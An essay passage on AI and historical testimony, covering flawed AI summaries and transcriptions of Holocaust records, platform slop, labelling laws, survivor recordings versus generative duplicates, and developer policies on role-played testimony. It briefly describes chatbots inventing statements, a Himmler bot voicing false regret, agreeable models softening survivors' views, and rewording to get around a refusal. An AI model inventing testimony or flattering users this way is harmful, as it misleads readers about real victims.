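A chatbot can search a catalogue and report that it found nothing if its developer has built it to, so the notice goes too far in claiming that generative AI cannot indicate when no information exists. Murray and Sternfeld recommend exploring the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which a chatbot can query a museum's database directly. Independent developers have built such connections to open data from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam and the Smithsonian in Washington. The chatbot then receives real catalogue entries, and the institution controls which ones it can retrieve. The chatbot may still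 describe a real document wrongly, but the reader can find the document by its catalogue number.

### What AI leaves out of real testimony

Archives have good reasons to use AI to transcribe, translate and summarise genuine testimony. A transcript makes a two-hour interview searchable, and a translation lets people read a letter in a language they don't know. But all three leave something out, and readers may never go back to the original.

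Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarise testimonies that Holocaust survivors had recorded in 1995. One survivor, Luisa D., was seven during the events she described. She recalled that when she was dying of thirst, her mother cut her own finger to give her drops of blood. The summary left this out. Any summary has to omit most of an interview, and a human assistant might also have chosen badly. But a model that favours what is typical of survivors' accounts will tend to omit details that only one witness reported, and these may be the most valuable to a historian.

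In late 2026 Yael Hacohen of Tel Aviv University published a study of three last messages by Holocaust victims. She put images of the messages through the steps an archive might use. Software cleaned up the images, and the program Transkribus read the handwriting. After a round of corrections, Anthropic's model Claude translated the text and wrote a catalogue description. NEWSru.co.il reported the results in *Использование ИИ может привести к потерям при архивировании свидетельств жертв Холокоста* (2026).

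One item was an illustrated poem about a night in the Theresienstadt ghetto by Eva Schulzová, whom the Germans deported there when she was ten and later murdered in Auschwitz. She ends it by asking how many more such nights will come. The software had trouble reading the last lines, which were in faint pencil, and its errors clustered on words that tied the poem to Theresienstadt. A cataloguer who relied on the transcript could have missed where she wrote it. Even a perfect transcript would have presented her words without her drawings.

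On 22 September 1943 the writer Eliezer Heiman, in hiding near Kovno in Lithuania, scratched the names of his family into two clay tablets. The software could not tell the letters from cracks, shadows and soot. The soot is evidence too, because it comes from the fire that destroyed the hiding place and killed the people in it. According to Israeli (2026), in *האתגר של זיכרון השואה בעידן הבינה המלאכותית* ("The challenge of Holocaust memory in the age of AI"), Hacohen also sees an echo of the biblical tablets of the law in the shape of Heiman's tablets. The third item was a piece of cloth on which Sal Bramson, a 25-year-old from Amsterdam, drew his prison cell and added captions in Dutch. He smuggled it to his mother in the collar of a shirt sent out for washing so that she could see how he lived, a purpose the captions alone do not show.

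Hacohen chose the items because they were difficult, so her results do not show how often AI fails on ordinary letters. She recommends that archives link every transcript to an image of the object, list each change the software made, and mark doubtful readings. This would also protect against the errors a language model may introduce when it corrects the text and fills a gap with a likely word. These errors are less visible than the gap itself, which warns the reader that a program could not read the word.

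AI can also open up records that few people would otherwise read. Researchers at Vilnius University have trained a model to read handwritten Yiddish, drawing on autobiographies from the 1930s. JNS reports an accuracy of about 95 percent. What this means depends on what the researchers counted. If 95 percent of words are right, a page of 300 words has 15 errors. If 95 percent of letters are right and an average word has five letters, the share of correct words is:

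0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

That leaves about 68 wrong words on the page. Either version would help a historian find relevant pages, but she should not quote from it unchecked, and the model's creator, Sergii Gurbych, says that people still need to correct the text by hand. Computers can also help study testimonies without rewriting anyone's words. Renana Keydar's laboratory at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem built a language model to follow how stories develop across many testimonies. Keydar's *Listening to Holocaust Testimonies in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives its aim as studying collective patterns while preserving individual voices.

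### What the memorials asked of platforms

Better archival records do not remove fabricated accounts from Facebook or TikTok. On 13 January 2026, German memorials and research institutions published an open letter to the companies that run social media platforms. A professional network, Digital History and Memory, had drafted it at the request of memorials affected by AI slop, according to KZ-Gedenkstätte Dachau's *Konsequentes Vorgehen gegen KI-generierte Holocaust-Verfälschungen auf Social Media Plattformen* (2026). The first signatories included the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald, Dachau, Neuengamme and Sachsenhausen, as well as the Jewish Museum Berlin and Arolsen Archives. Nearly forty others joined them, among them the Mauthausen memorial in Austria and Kazerne Dossin in Belgium. They asked platforms to:

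- act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it
- let users report such content as misinformation
- exclude the accounts that spread it from all payment schemes
- label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the label is missing
- work with memorials, archives and experts to improve detection

ynetnews' *Germany urges ban on AI-generated fake Holocaust images to prevent historical distortion* reports that the German government supported the call. Iris Groschek of the Neuengamme memorial told the German newspaper FAZ (2026) that Meta's platforms were a particular problem.

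The Hamburg memorials' page with the letter lists the signatories but no replies from Meta or TikTok. Both companies already required users to label realistic AI video and sound, and TikTok also required labels on realistic AI images. Neither company's rule covered written captions. Enforcement on Facebook was still patchy about half a year after the letter, when Possin found Meta's label on only a third of the AI-generated posts in his sample.

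Stopping payments would probably reduce AI slop more than any other measure. A page owner who earns less than a dollar from a typical post has little reason to continue without the payment. The company also has to know whom it is paying, whereas it can only guess who wrote a caption. But stopping payments would not affect deniers and forgers, who do not need the money, or people who earn money elsewhere by selling guides to making viral videos.

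The demand to remove all unlabelled AI content is riskier. A platform would need a detector to enforce it, and detectors make many mistakes with unusual human writing. A survivor's grandson could lose his account for posting her translated memories, while a careful forger could escape detection. The signatories also did not define distortion. They support some uses of AI in teaching, so a platform would have to distinguish a museum's labelled animation from a page owner's invented violinist. Its staff cannot do that from the picture alone, so cooperation with archives matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. An archive can check whether a named prisoner existed, though it would need staff for this too.

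### Which labels the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add these marks, but negotiators agreed in May 2026 on a deadline of 2 December 2026. On that timetable, the duty now covers both old and new systems. It does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing, such as correcting the punctuation in a transcript.

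The Act also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It requires disclosure of AI-generated text only when the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

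China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require services to put a visible notice on AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden notice and warn readers when they find it. A user can ask for a version without the visible notice, but the service must then make the user responsible for labelling it and must keep a record for at least six months.

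California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and sound, but not text. Providers must place hidden marks in this material and offer a free tool for detecting them. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the information in these marks.

| | Hidden mark in plain text | Visible label on plain text |
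|---|---|---|
| European Union | Required of AI providers | Only for some public-interest text |
| China | Required in files | Required, with exceptions on request |
| California | Not required | Not required |

A hidden mark in plain text is difficult to make durable, because any data attached to the file disappears when someone copies the words. The mark has to lie in the choice of words. In one method, software secretly divides the vocabulary in half before each token and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from one half. Ordinary text would draw about 50 percent of its tokens from the favoured halves. Suppose marked text draws 65 percent. A caption of 104 words, the median in Possin's sample, has about 139 tokens, so its distance from ordinary text, in standard deviations, is:

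(0.65 − 0.5) × 139 / √(139 × 0.25) ≈ 3.5

An unmarked text would score that high about once in 4,000 times, so the score is fairly good evidence of a watermark. For a two-sentence quotation of 30 tokens, the score is only 1.6, and about one unmarked quotation in twenty would reach it. Rewording the text also weakens the mark, and someone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out. Murray and Sternfeld judge that watermarking does not yet meet the standard of trust archives need.

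If Marta's story appeared on Facebook today with a generated portrait, European law would probably require a label on the picture, at least if it showed her in a real camp. The text might not need one, because the page owner could say that he had reviewed it and took responsibility for it. He may also live in Pakistan or Sri Lanka. The Act can apply to people outside the Union if the output is used within it. But to enforce it over a post that earned 81 cents, a European regulator would have to identify him and find a way to collect a fine.

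## Deciding whether an AI may speak as a witness

Museums, archives and schools can also put a talking witness on display themselves. The memorial that holds Hanna's cassette could install a screen on which she answers visitors' questions. The memorial would be responsible for every sentence, so no regulator would have to search for an anonymous page owner. Much depends on whether the software plays answers that a survivor recorded or writes new ones for her.

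### Playing back recorded answers

Dimensions in Testimony, conceived in 2010, is the best-known system that uses recorded answers. An interviewer asks a survivor about 1,000 questions in a studio full of cameras, and each answer becomes a separate video clip. When a visitor asks a question aloud, software turns it into search terms, looks for the most suitable clip and plays it. If nothing fits, the software plays a standard clip in which the survivor asks the visitor to rephrase the question or declines to comment. Staff later read the logs and link badly matched questions to better clips by hand. The USC Shoah Foundation, which runs the project, says it does not edit, alter or censor any answer.

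Recording is expensive and hard on the survivor. PBS's *How technology helps preserve the testimony of Holocaust survivors* describes five days of filming with more than 50 cameras, which produce 16 to 20 hours of testimony. Gamber's *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* (2025) reports that the first studio, in Los Angeles, had over 100 cameras and cost $2.5 million. Aaron Elster, who survived as a child in hiding, wore the same clothes all week and sat still for hours under bright lights. Sam Harris, another child survivor, sweated through his T-shirts because he put himself back into each scene before describing it. He went through with it so that people a century from now could "look you in the face, ask a question". USC Shoah Foundation's *Humanity Meets Technology* (2019) reports that 19 people had given such interviews by then, and the foundation later said it had no capacity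 to record more.

Visitors have to learn how to talk to the system. Gamber watched twenty people, one at a time, question the recording of Renée Firestone, an Auschwitz survivor, at a museum in Los Angeles. They asked questions they would probably not have asked Firestone in person, such as how much she weighed when she was freed. Questions with two parts often failed. One visitor got no answer after asking whether anyone else had supported her in the camps when she was separated from her sister Klara. When asked where she grew up, the recorded Firestone talks at length about a happy childhood and names the town only at the end. In larger theatres, a guide rewords visitors' questions until the software finds a clip.

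A clip that doesn't match the question can mislead people even though every word in it is genuine. Suppose a visitor asks whether Hanna ever stole from other prisoners, and the software plays a clip about stealing potatoes from the SS kitchen that begins, "Of course, everybody did." The visitor would wrongly conclude that she had admitted to stealing from other prisoners.

### Writing new answers in a survivor's voice

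The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm introduced the term "digital duplicate" in 2024 for a partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreation of a real person. One example is DigiDan, a language model that imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Researchers used it to test whether experts could tell its answers from his. Kozlovski and Makhortykh count Dimensions in Testimony as a simple duplicate, but they are mainly interested in generative duplicates, which would not be limited to recorded answers.

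To build a duplicate of a survivor, a developer gives a language model her testimony, either by training it further on the testimony or by having the software fetch relevant passages for each question. The model writes an answer, a second program speaks it in a copy of the survivor's voice, and a third animates her face to match. Visitors can interrupt and ask follow-up questions. A duplicate of Firestone would certainly have answered a question about who supported her. If her testimony mentioned a friend, the duplicate might have named that friend. If it didn't, the duplicate might have made one up.

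| | Recorded answers | Generative duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the words | The survivor | A language model |
| Unforeseen question | Request to rephrase, or no comment | A new answer |
| Typical error | Genuine answer to a different question | Invented statement |
| Checks before opening | Staff can watch every clip | Staff can test a sample |

The last row matters most to a museum. One employee could watch all 20 hours of a survivor's clips in half a working week. Nobody can read a duplicate's answers in advance. If 200 visitors a day ask five questions each, and one answer in 200 contains an invention, the number of inventions in a year of 300 days is:

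200 × 5 × 300 / 200 = 1,500

Even an accurate duplicate of a witness can damage testimony. A model that rephrased the account of the woman who remembered four chimneys burning during the revolt at Auschwitz might correct the number to one. Visitors would then hear a more accurate statement but lose her own words and the evidence of how the revolt had affected her.

### Five conditions and Eva Kor

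Danaher and Nyholm propose the minimally viable permissibility principle as a test for any digital duplicate. Creating and using one is permissible if the situation does not call for the real person's presence, the person has given informed consent, the duplicate has some positive value, the people who interact with it know what it is, and its makers have taken suitable steps to guard against harm. Kozlovski and Makhortykh apply this test to an imagined generative duplicate of a Holocaust survivor, with Eva Kor as their main example.

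Kor was born in a Romanian village in 1934. In Auschwitz, Josef Mengele's staff experimented on her and her twin sister Miriam, the only members of the family to survive. In January 1995 she returned to the camp with Hans Münch, a doctor who had worked there and whom a Polish court had acquitted of war crimes. Beside the ruins of the gas chambers she signed a statement that included the words "In my own name, I forgive all Nazis". Her position remains controversial among survivors. She recorded an interview for Dimensions in Testimony in 2016 and died in 2019. Anyone can still ask the recording questions online.

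Some people reject any duplicate of a survivor because they think only someone who was there can testify, and that anything a machine produces is a simulation, however accurate. The poet Paul Celan, whose parents died after the Nazis' Romanian allies deported them, wrote that no one bears witness for the witness. Others object that it is disrespectful to have a machine recount someone's worst memories. Kozlovski and Makhortykh reply that this debate is becoming theoretical, since soon there will be no survivors left to meet. That does not answer the objection, because museums will still have tens of thousands of recordings after the last survivor dies, and could show film of Kor instead of a duplicate of her.

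Consent is harder to obtain for a generative duplicate than for a recording. Survivors who sat for Dimensions in Testimony could take breaks, stop the cameras and bring their families, and they knew what they had said. A survivor who agrees to a generative duplicate agrees to statements that nobody can predict. Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt whether informed consent is possible in that case. They also worry that elderly survivors may not fully understand the technology, or may agree too readily because they want their story to reach people. Whatever Kor signed in 2016, she died more than three years before ChatGPT appeared and could hardly have imagined a program writing new answers for her.

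If a survivor has died, relatives or the archive would have to decide whether to give permission, and they may disagree. It is also unclear who could withdraw permission later, or how anyone would enforce the withdrawal once copies were in use. A museum that records a living survivor could settle much of this in a written agreement that lists permitted topics and uses, sets a date on which permission ends, and names someone who can have the system switched off.

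Danaher and Nyholm require a duplicate to have only minimal positive value, enough to exclude pointless or harmful ones. Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider that standard too low for duplicates of genocide survivors and ask instead whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A museum should count only what the duplicate adds to the recordings it already holds. If a class learns about Mengele's experiments equally well from Kor's own clips, the museum should not count that lesson as a benefit of generating new ones.

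For a museum to be transparent, its visitors need to know both that they are talking to a machine and which of the machine's sentences came from Kor. A sign at the entrance can cover the first point but not the second, and a generative model does not reliably track the source of each phrase.

The last condition concerns harm. A duplicate could easily misrepresent Kor, who spoke of forgiveness but also of anger and sorrow. Stressing the anger and sorrow would distort what she stood for, while talking only of forgiveness would turn her into a caricature. A museum might have the duplicate say, "Come hear me speak at the museum this Thursday." Kozlovski and Makhortykh compare a duplicate used this way to a golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend that obeys its maker. Or a visitor might ask whether Rwandans should forgive the killers of 1994. We can't infer Kor's answer from her forgiveness of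 the Nazis, and a duplicate that answered anyway would resemble a dybbuk, a spirit that enters a body and speaks through it.

Chatbots have already made such mistakes. A chatbot posing as the SS leader Heinrich Himmler told a user that his actions had gone "much further than I intended" and that he regretted them. When someone asked an Anne Frank chatbot for schools who was to blame for her death, it suggested focusing on learning from the past. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, so a duplicate of Kor built on one would probably favour her more comforting views.

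Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that museum staff reduce harm by warning visitors about invented statements beforehand, discussing the conversation with them afterwards and regularly auditing the answers. To discourage emotional attachment, the duplicate could have short sessions, ask no questions of its own and keep no memory of earlier visits. They also point out that staff may take the blame for a statement that none of them chose. They conclude that a duplicate could meet the conditions on presence, value and transparency, that consent and harm need much more work, and that no general verdict is possible yet.

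### When a duplicate may say "I"

A duplicate could avoid some of these problems by never using the first person. It would say "Eva mentioned" or "She believed", as a museum guide does. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think this would make the conversation less immersive, so they propose that the duplicate say "I" when it quotes the survivor's testimony and introduce everything else with a disclaimer.

Their own example shows how hard the rule is to follow. If a visitor asks about the Sonderkommando, the prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the gas chambers and crematoria, the duplicate might begin, "Although I did not work as a Sonderkommando", and then report what another survivor said. That opening is true of Kor, but if she never said it, the model supplied the first-person wording. A stricter version would start with "Eva Kor did not work in the Sonderkommando".

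A model told to quote accurately may still change a word or join two sentences. A developer could instead divide the testimony into numbered passages and let the model choose only a number. Ordinary software would then play the matching piece of the original recording, so the model would never write in the first person. A narrator with a clearly different voice could read any background that the model wrote. If the same cloned voice read both the testimony and the background, visitors would soon forget the disclaimer.

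Quotations can still mislead when software moves them to a new context. "In my own name, I forgive all Nazis" would satisfy the rule as an answer to the question about Rwanda, and visitors would draw the wrong conclusion. A museum can reduce this risk by displaying the interviewer's original question or the occasion on which the survivor spoke. This would also help when a system that uses only recordings plays a mismatched clip.

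### The Social Democrats' Jeanette Wolff

In 2026 Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) presented an AI version of Jeanette Wolff, a Jewish member of the party who survived Nazi camps and sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, in the 1950s. *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?* ("ChatGPT, will you build me a Holocaust survivor?"; Ginsburg, 2026) describes an elderly woman who sits motionless except for two twitching fingers. She introduces herself in an almost ghostly calm voice as the only female concentration camp survivor ever to enter the Bundestag, and says she lost almost her entire family in the Holocaust.

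The headline material for the article in *Die Zeit* calls the project a *Frevel*, or sacrilege, and reports that other institutions are planning similar avatars. A photo caption contrasts the real Wolff, a person full of contradictions, with a clone that utters fashionable phrases. The objection is partly to what the clone leaves out. Whoever builds a witness is likely to want someone dignified whose views suit the present, and can remove whatever was difficult about the real person.

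Wolff died in 1976, so she could not agree to the project or correct it. The SPD may have a better claim than most to honour her, since she spent her political life in the party, but it also has more to gain than a museum would from what she appears to say. If the AI version of her endorsed the party's position on migration or rearmament, voters would hear a concentration camp survivor supporting a policy she never knew about.

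Wolff's introduction is a small example of the problem. Its sentence about who has "ever" entered the Bundestag also covers the five decades since her death. Historians can write that sentence about her, but she could have spoken only about her own time.

The party did not need to invent words for her, because a catalogue from the Deutscher Bundestag quotes her speaking in parliament for those who had themselves been in the camps. She said that barbed wire must never again surround people, and that a system of terror must never again plunge the world into misery. An actor could give her own name and read this aloud, and listeners would know whose words and whose voice they were hearing.

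### What new sentences could add

One argument for generative duplicates is that they could answer questions no interviewer thought to ask. Dimensions in Testimony was built around questions from hundreds of students and members of the public, and visitors still ask new ones. A generative system could also connect a survivor's account to other sources, leave out graphic details for young children, or turn a written statement into speech for people who struggle with long texts. Kozlovski and Makhortykh hope it would draw attention to survivors whom museums overlook because they were less articulate on camera. In August 2026, Makhortykh again listed more responsive avatars of survivors among the possible benefits of AI, provided their makers act responsibly.

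Most of these benefits do not require a survivor's face and voice. A chatbot that speaks as a guide can answer an unexpected question, cite several testimonies and adjust its language for a ten-year-old. It can introduce a little-known survivor and then play her recording. But it does not give the feeling of talking to her, which supporters value highly. Susan Abrams, who heads the Illinois Holocaust Museum, told PBS that human interaction is the most powerful way to develop empathy and that the interactive recordings provide it "in a very special way".

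A wide audience can also become a problem once a clip leaves the museum. In June 2025 the World Jewish Congress posted a 23-second animated video of Anne Frank. Hoodline's *Baltimore Jewish Leaders Sound Alarm As AI Holocaust Content Floods The Web* (2026), citing the news agency JTA, reports that it drew about 16,000 likes, more than the invented violinist Henek did. Yves Kugelmann of the Anne Frank Fonds, the foundation that Frank's father set up, warned that such footage would stay online and feared that future viewers would find it harder to tell genuine testimony from invention. A visitor who films a duplicate on her phone and posts ten seconds of it creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

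### People who left no record

The strongest reason to invent a voice is that the real one is lost. Most victims of the Holocaust left no testimony, and neither did most people who lived through slavery or colonial famines. Survivors have long tried to fill this gap. Fritzie Fritzshall, who recorded her testimony for the Illinois museum, said that survivors "have become the voice for those that did not survive". She could speak for the dead because she had been in Auschwitz herself, and a model has no comparable connection to them.

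*Let Them Speak*, a project by the historian Gabor Mihaly Toth, offers an alternative. It searches existing testimonies for fragments that describe similar experiences and groups them into an anthology. A visitor who wants to know what a murdered woman may have felt on a transport can read what several survivors of transports said about their own experiences.

The literary scholar Saidiya Hartman's 2008 essay *Venus in Two Acts* is about two African girls who died aboard the slave ship *Recovery*. In 1792 a London court tried the captain, John Kimber, for their murder and acquitted him. The trial records contain very little about one of the girls, called Venus. Hartman used the term "critical fabulation" for writing about such people by rearranging what the records contain, telling events from other points of view and openly imagining what might have happened. She considered writing a scene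 in which the two girls comforted each other, but decided against it because she found no grounds for it in the records and thought it would console readers more than it would honour the girls.

Hartman's method differs from an AI witness in its restraint. She showed readers where the evidence ended and presented the speculation as her own. If asked, an AI speaking as Venus would describe the friendship Hartman imagined in the first person, and in the same tone as events from the trial record.

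As Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) argue in *TIMECAPSULE*, AI invention can still be useful for thinking about the past. They trained a language model only on texts from 1800 to 1875, about 136,000 mostly British documents with 16 billion words, so that it would have no information about later events. When they asked it about things that did not yet exist, it explained them using Victorian ideas, and described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". Grigorian and Yaghoobian treat such answers as clues to how people of the period connected ideas, in this case calculation and the living body, rather than as errors. This is a fairly safe use of invention because nobody would mistake the description for a fact.

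The same model would be a poor substitute for people who left no record, because it was trained on the records of people who did. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37 percent of its corpus, and biographies and memoirs 5 percent. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones five to one. Grigorian and Yaghoobian deliberately kept the prejudices of these texts so that scholars could study them. If a museum asked the model to speak as an enslaved woman or a mill girl, its answers would draw largely on what officials, owners and reformers wrote about such women. Hartman made much the same complaint about the records of the slave trade.

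The project also offers weak evidence that AI-generated testimony could lead people to doubt genuine documents. Two humanities scholars examined a mixture of real Victorian excerpts and the model's output, and each mistook about 40 percent of the real excerpts for machine text. Two people are too few to support a general claim, but a museum that displays invented testimony beside real letters should expect some visitors to doubt the letters.

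A museum that wants to imagine a lost voice can borrow Hartman's safeguards by naming the person who wrote the text, saying "perhaps" where the evidence runs out, and showing the few surviving documents next to it. The Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Is AI Writing History?* (2026), a report on a June conference at the Wannsee memorial in Berlin, similarly welcomes artistic and educational uses of AI but says they "must never be mistaken for authentic historical representations".

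### Refugees and atomic bomb survivors

Institutions sometimes create artificial witnesses even when real ones are available. In 2025, a research centre at the United Nations University built two chatbot avatars. "Amina" was an invented woman who had fled Sudan and lived in a camp in Chad, and "Abdalla" was an invented fighter from the militia that drove out many people like her. That July, 404 Media reported that people who tried the avatars in workshops had objected that refugees can speak for themselves. The researchers called the project an experiment, but they suggested in their paper that such avatars could help make a case to donors.

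Amina is harder to justify than a duplicate of Kor. An aid agency can send someone to a camp in Chad with a recorder and a consent form, and a real refugee may say things that donors do not expect or complain about the agency. Amina's makers can describe her as typical of thousands of women, but she adds no evidence about any of them. Because she is not a copy of a real person, her makers have nobody to ask for consent, and the consent condition does nothing to protect the refugees she is supposed to represent.

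Developers in Hiroshima instead filmed survivors of the atomic bomb answering questions, and software selects a clip to answer each visitor's question, much as in Dimensions in Testimony. The average age of Japan's atomic bomb survivors passed 86 in 2025, so recording them is as urgent as recording the last Holocaust survivors. Dimensions in Testimony also includes Xia Shuqin, who survived the Nanjing massacre as a child.

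### What visitors take away

Visitors respond to interactive recordings. Shoshana Buchholz-Miller, who worked at the Illinois museum, said visitors usually gasp audibly when the survivor appears. She told an interviewer that they address the recording as "you" because "they really think they're talking to this person". A user study in *Preserving Conversations with Contemporary Holocaust Witnesses* (Kolb and Kranzlmüller, 2021) found that a survivor's interactive 3D testimony could convey emotion, and that people enjoyed it more when the software matched their questions correctly.

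None of this shows that visitors learned more than they would have from an ordinary film. Judging by enjoyment could even favour the wrong design, since a generative duplicate always has a fitting answer and might please visitors more by inventing one. The experiments with life stories of Einstein and Curie also give some reason for doubt, because people remembered the written versions better than the deepfakes. Nobody seems to have published a test of what people learned or misunderstood from the refugee avatars or the Hiroshima recordings.

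A museum could run its own test at the exit by showing visitors ten statements on the topics they had asked about, five from the survivor's testimony and five written by a model, and asking which ones the survivor had made. A hundred visitors would give 1,000 answers. If they were only guessing, about 50 percent of the answers would be right, give or take 3 points. A result in that range would mean that visitors could not tell the survivor's statements from the model's, regardless of any sign at the entrance. The museum would have to correct the false statements before visitors went home.

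Hanna's memorial fairly clearly should not have an AI speak as her. It has one cassette, a son who can speak for the family but not for her, and no way to ask whether she would have wanted an AI version of herself. It could instead build a guide that speaks in its own voice, answers questions about the camp from documents, and plays Hanna's recording when she talked about the subject. If a visitor asks what she thought of the guards' children and she never mentioned them, the guide should say that she was never asked about them.

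## Writing and testing a model policy on role-played testimony

An AI developer has to decide how its model should respond to everyone who asks it to speak as a person from the past, while a museum decides only about one talking witness in one building. The developer usually knows nothing about these users except what they type, and a teacher, a novelist and the owner of the page that posted Marta's story might all send the same request. A written rule would guide the model's responses and let outsiders know what to expect, but none of the large developers appears to have published one for historical testimony.

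### What developers' rules already cover

The most detailed public rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. By default, a model must not mislead users or anyone else. Fiction is an exception because nobody expects it to be true. In one example, a user writing satire asks for made-up government statistics, and the model should supply them. When a user asks for role-play, the model should play the part without imposing a neutral point of view, so it could speak as an invented survivor of a siege.

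Other rules, which users cannot switch off, bar a model from writing content that demeans a protected group or praises violent extremism. Adding a disclaimer to extremist propaganda does not make it acceptable. These rules would block a simulated Anne Frank from repeating antisemitic stories about money. They apply less clearly to denial, which can be polite, as when a simulated Ukrainian villager denies the famine by "remembering" full barns in 1933.

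The rules on forgery leave a similar gap. OpenAI wants its models to refuse to explain how to copy a doctor's signature, even for a user who only wants a faster insurance payment. Faking an archive stamp is comparable, but this medical example is the closest one in the rules. OpenAI also wants its models to assume good intentions when a request is unclear, and never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. Someone who asks for a ghetto diary without giving a reason would probably get one. But a model that speaks aloud must keep to its preset voices, so it could not imitate Hanna's.

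Separate rules apply to users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban deceit, spam, impersonation, and using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A dead prisoner cannot consent, and the policies do not specify who could consent for her. Marta has no likeness to protect because she never existed. The page owner breaks the ban on deceit only when he posts her story as true, which happens outside the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's behaviour can do little to control how people later use a text, and relies mainly on other parts of its system for that.

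OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe stricter limits for teenagers, introduced in December 2025, under which models refuse violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, teenagers' safety comes first even when it conflicts with other goals. A model could therefore refuse to play a stretcher-bearer on the Somme for a class of fifteen-year-olds, depending on how vividly the character describes the wounded. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises. This might help when a user asks a character to confirm a massacre that never took place, though OpenAI's summary of the update does not mention historical role-play.

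Other developers take similar positions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere statements, so role-play set up by a user does not count as lying. Under it, Claude should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best across all of them. Anthropic's usage policy bans deceptive uses. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, addresses the problem most directly. It bans impersonating a person, living or dead, without disclosure and in order to deceive, as well as passing off AI content as human work for the same purpose. It allows exceptions for education and art.

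Character.AI, a service where people build and share chatbot characters, including historical figures, tells users in the chat to treat what a character says as fiction. The notice is clear, but it isn't included when someone copies the character's words. In November 2025, the service stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

These rules mostly cover lying by models or users. They give little guidance for cases where a pupil posts a soldier's invented memories with no intent to deceive and a stranger mistakes them for real ones.

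### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

OpenAI had to restrict depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. within three weeks of launching an app for its video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. The model makes short, realistic clips with sound. Users needed permission to depict living people but not historical figures, and some made demeaning videos of King. His daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him while it strengthened its protections for historical figures. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting such people, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Other estates could also ask OpenAI to exclude the people they represented.

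Living celebrities also objected. A complaint from the actor Bryan Cranston led OpenAI to tighten its controls on celebrity likenesses that autumn (Biometric Update, *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*).

This arrangement protects people who have somebody to speak for them. King has an estate with lawyers, whereas a family murdered in a small village may have left no relatives. The arrangement also depends on someone noticing and objecting. A respectful clip in which King recalls a march he never attended might have drawn no complaint, but it would be a bigger problem for a historian than an obvious insult.

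Video is also easier to mark than text. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that, as of March 2026, OpenAI was putting visible and invisible marks and C2PA metadata on every Sora video. A paragraph pasted from a chat has no visible mark, and any hidden mark that the law requires is hard to detect in a short quotation.

### Allowing it as fiction

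The simplest policy is to treat role-played testimony as fiction and allow it unless it breaks another rule. Novelists have long invented first-person narrators, and few people would want a law against it. Pupils who question a role-played stretcher-bearer have to think about what he could have seen from where he stood. Nobody can predict how an answer will be used when the model generates it, so it makes sense to hold responsible whoever later passes the text off as real. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is a way of taking sides.

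Text easily loses the context that marked it as fiction. A novel's cover, author's name and place on the shelf identify it as fiction, but readers can still mistake it for fact. Daniel Defoe published *A Journal of the Plague Year* in 1722 as the memoir of a Londoner who had lived through the plague of 1665. Defoe had been a small child at the time, but for decades many readers took the book for a genuine account. Only the user's question marks a chatbot's answer as fiction, and people rarely copy the question along with the answer.

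People normally paste answers they like into posts, so a policy that works only while the text stays in the chat does not protect those who find it elsewhere. Supporters can reply that the problem is careless copying, but copying an answer this way takes little carelessness.

### Refusing it for atrocities

A developer could instead have the model refuse to speak as a victim, witness or perpetrator of an atrocity. Users seem to lose little, because the model can send them to genuine accounts. The USC Shoah Foundation alone holds more than 60,000. The model also does not need to judge whether a user is being honest. A single invented survivor does little harm, but a popular chatbot might produce a hundred thousand, and no one could tell that from a single conversation. Refusals are easy to recognise, so outsiders can check whether the company follows its own rule. The strongest argument for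 refusing may be that relatives of the dead did not ask to compete with a machine over who gets to say what happened.

Such a rule would stop a novelist from trying out a narrator in a labour camp, and a teacher from preparing a scene about a slave market. It would most affect people writing about histories with few surviving first-person accounts, where being told to read the real testimony is not much help. For example, novelists have very few accounts of the Middle Passage, the voyage on which slave ships carried Africans to the Americas.

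The developer would also need a list of atrocities. Governments still disagree about whether to call the killing of the Armenians a genocide, so the developer would take a side by including or omitting it. A long list would cover much of history, since an account of medieval town life may include a massacre, while a short one would protect only the best-known victims.

A forger could easily get around the refusal by asking for a third-person story, which the policy allows, and then changing "she remembered" to "I remember".

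### Allowing it with conditions

The same 400 words can be a chapter of a novel or a forged record, and the request often indicates which one the user wants. A novelist rarely needs a real archive's catalogue number or 500 narrators. A conditional policy would have the model write the chapter, leave out whatever mainly helps to deceive, and state in the text that the speaker is invented. This statement would barely inconvenience a novelist, since she can delete it.

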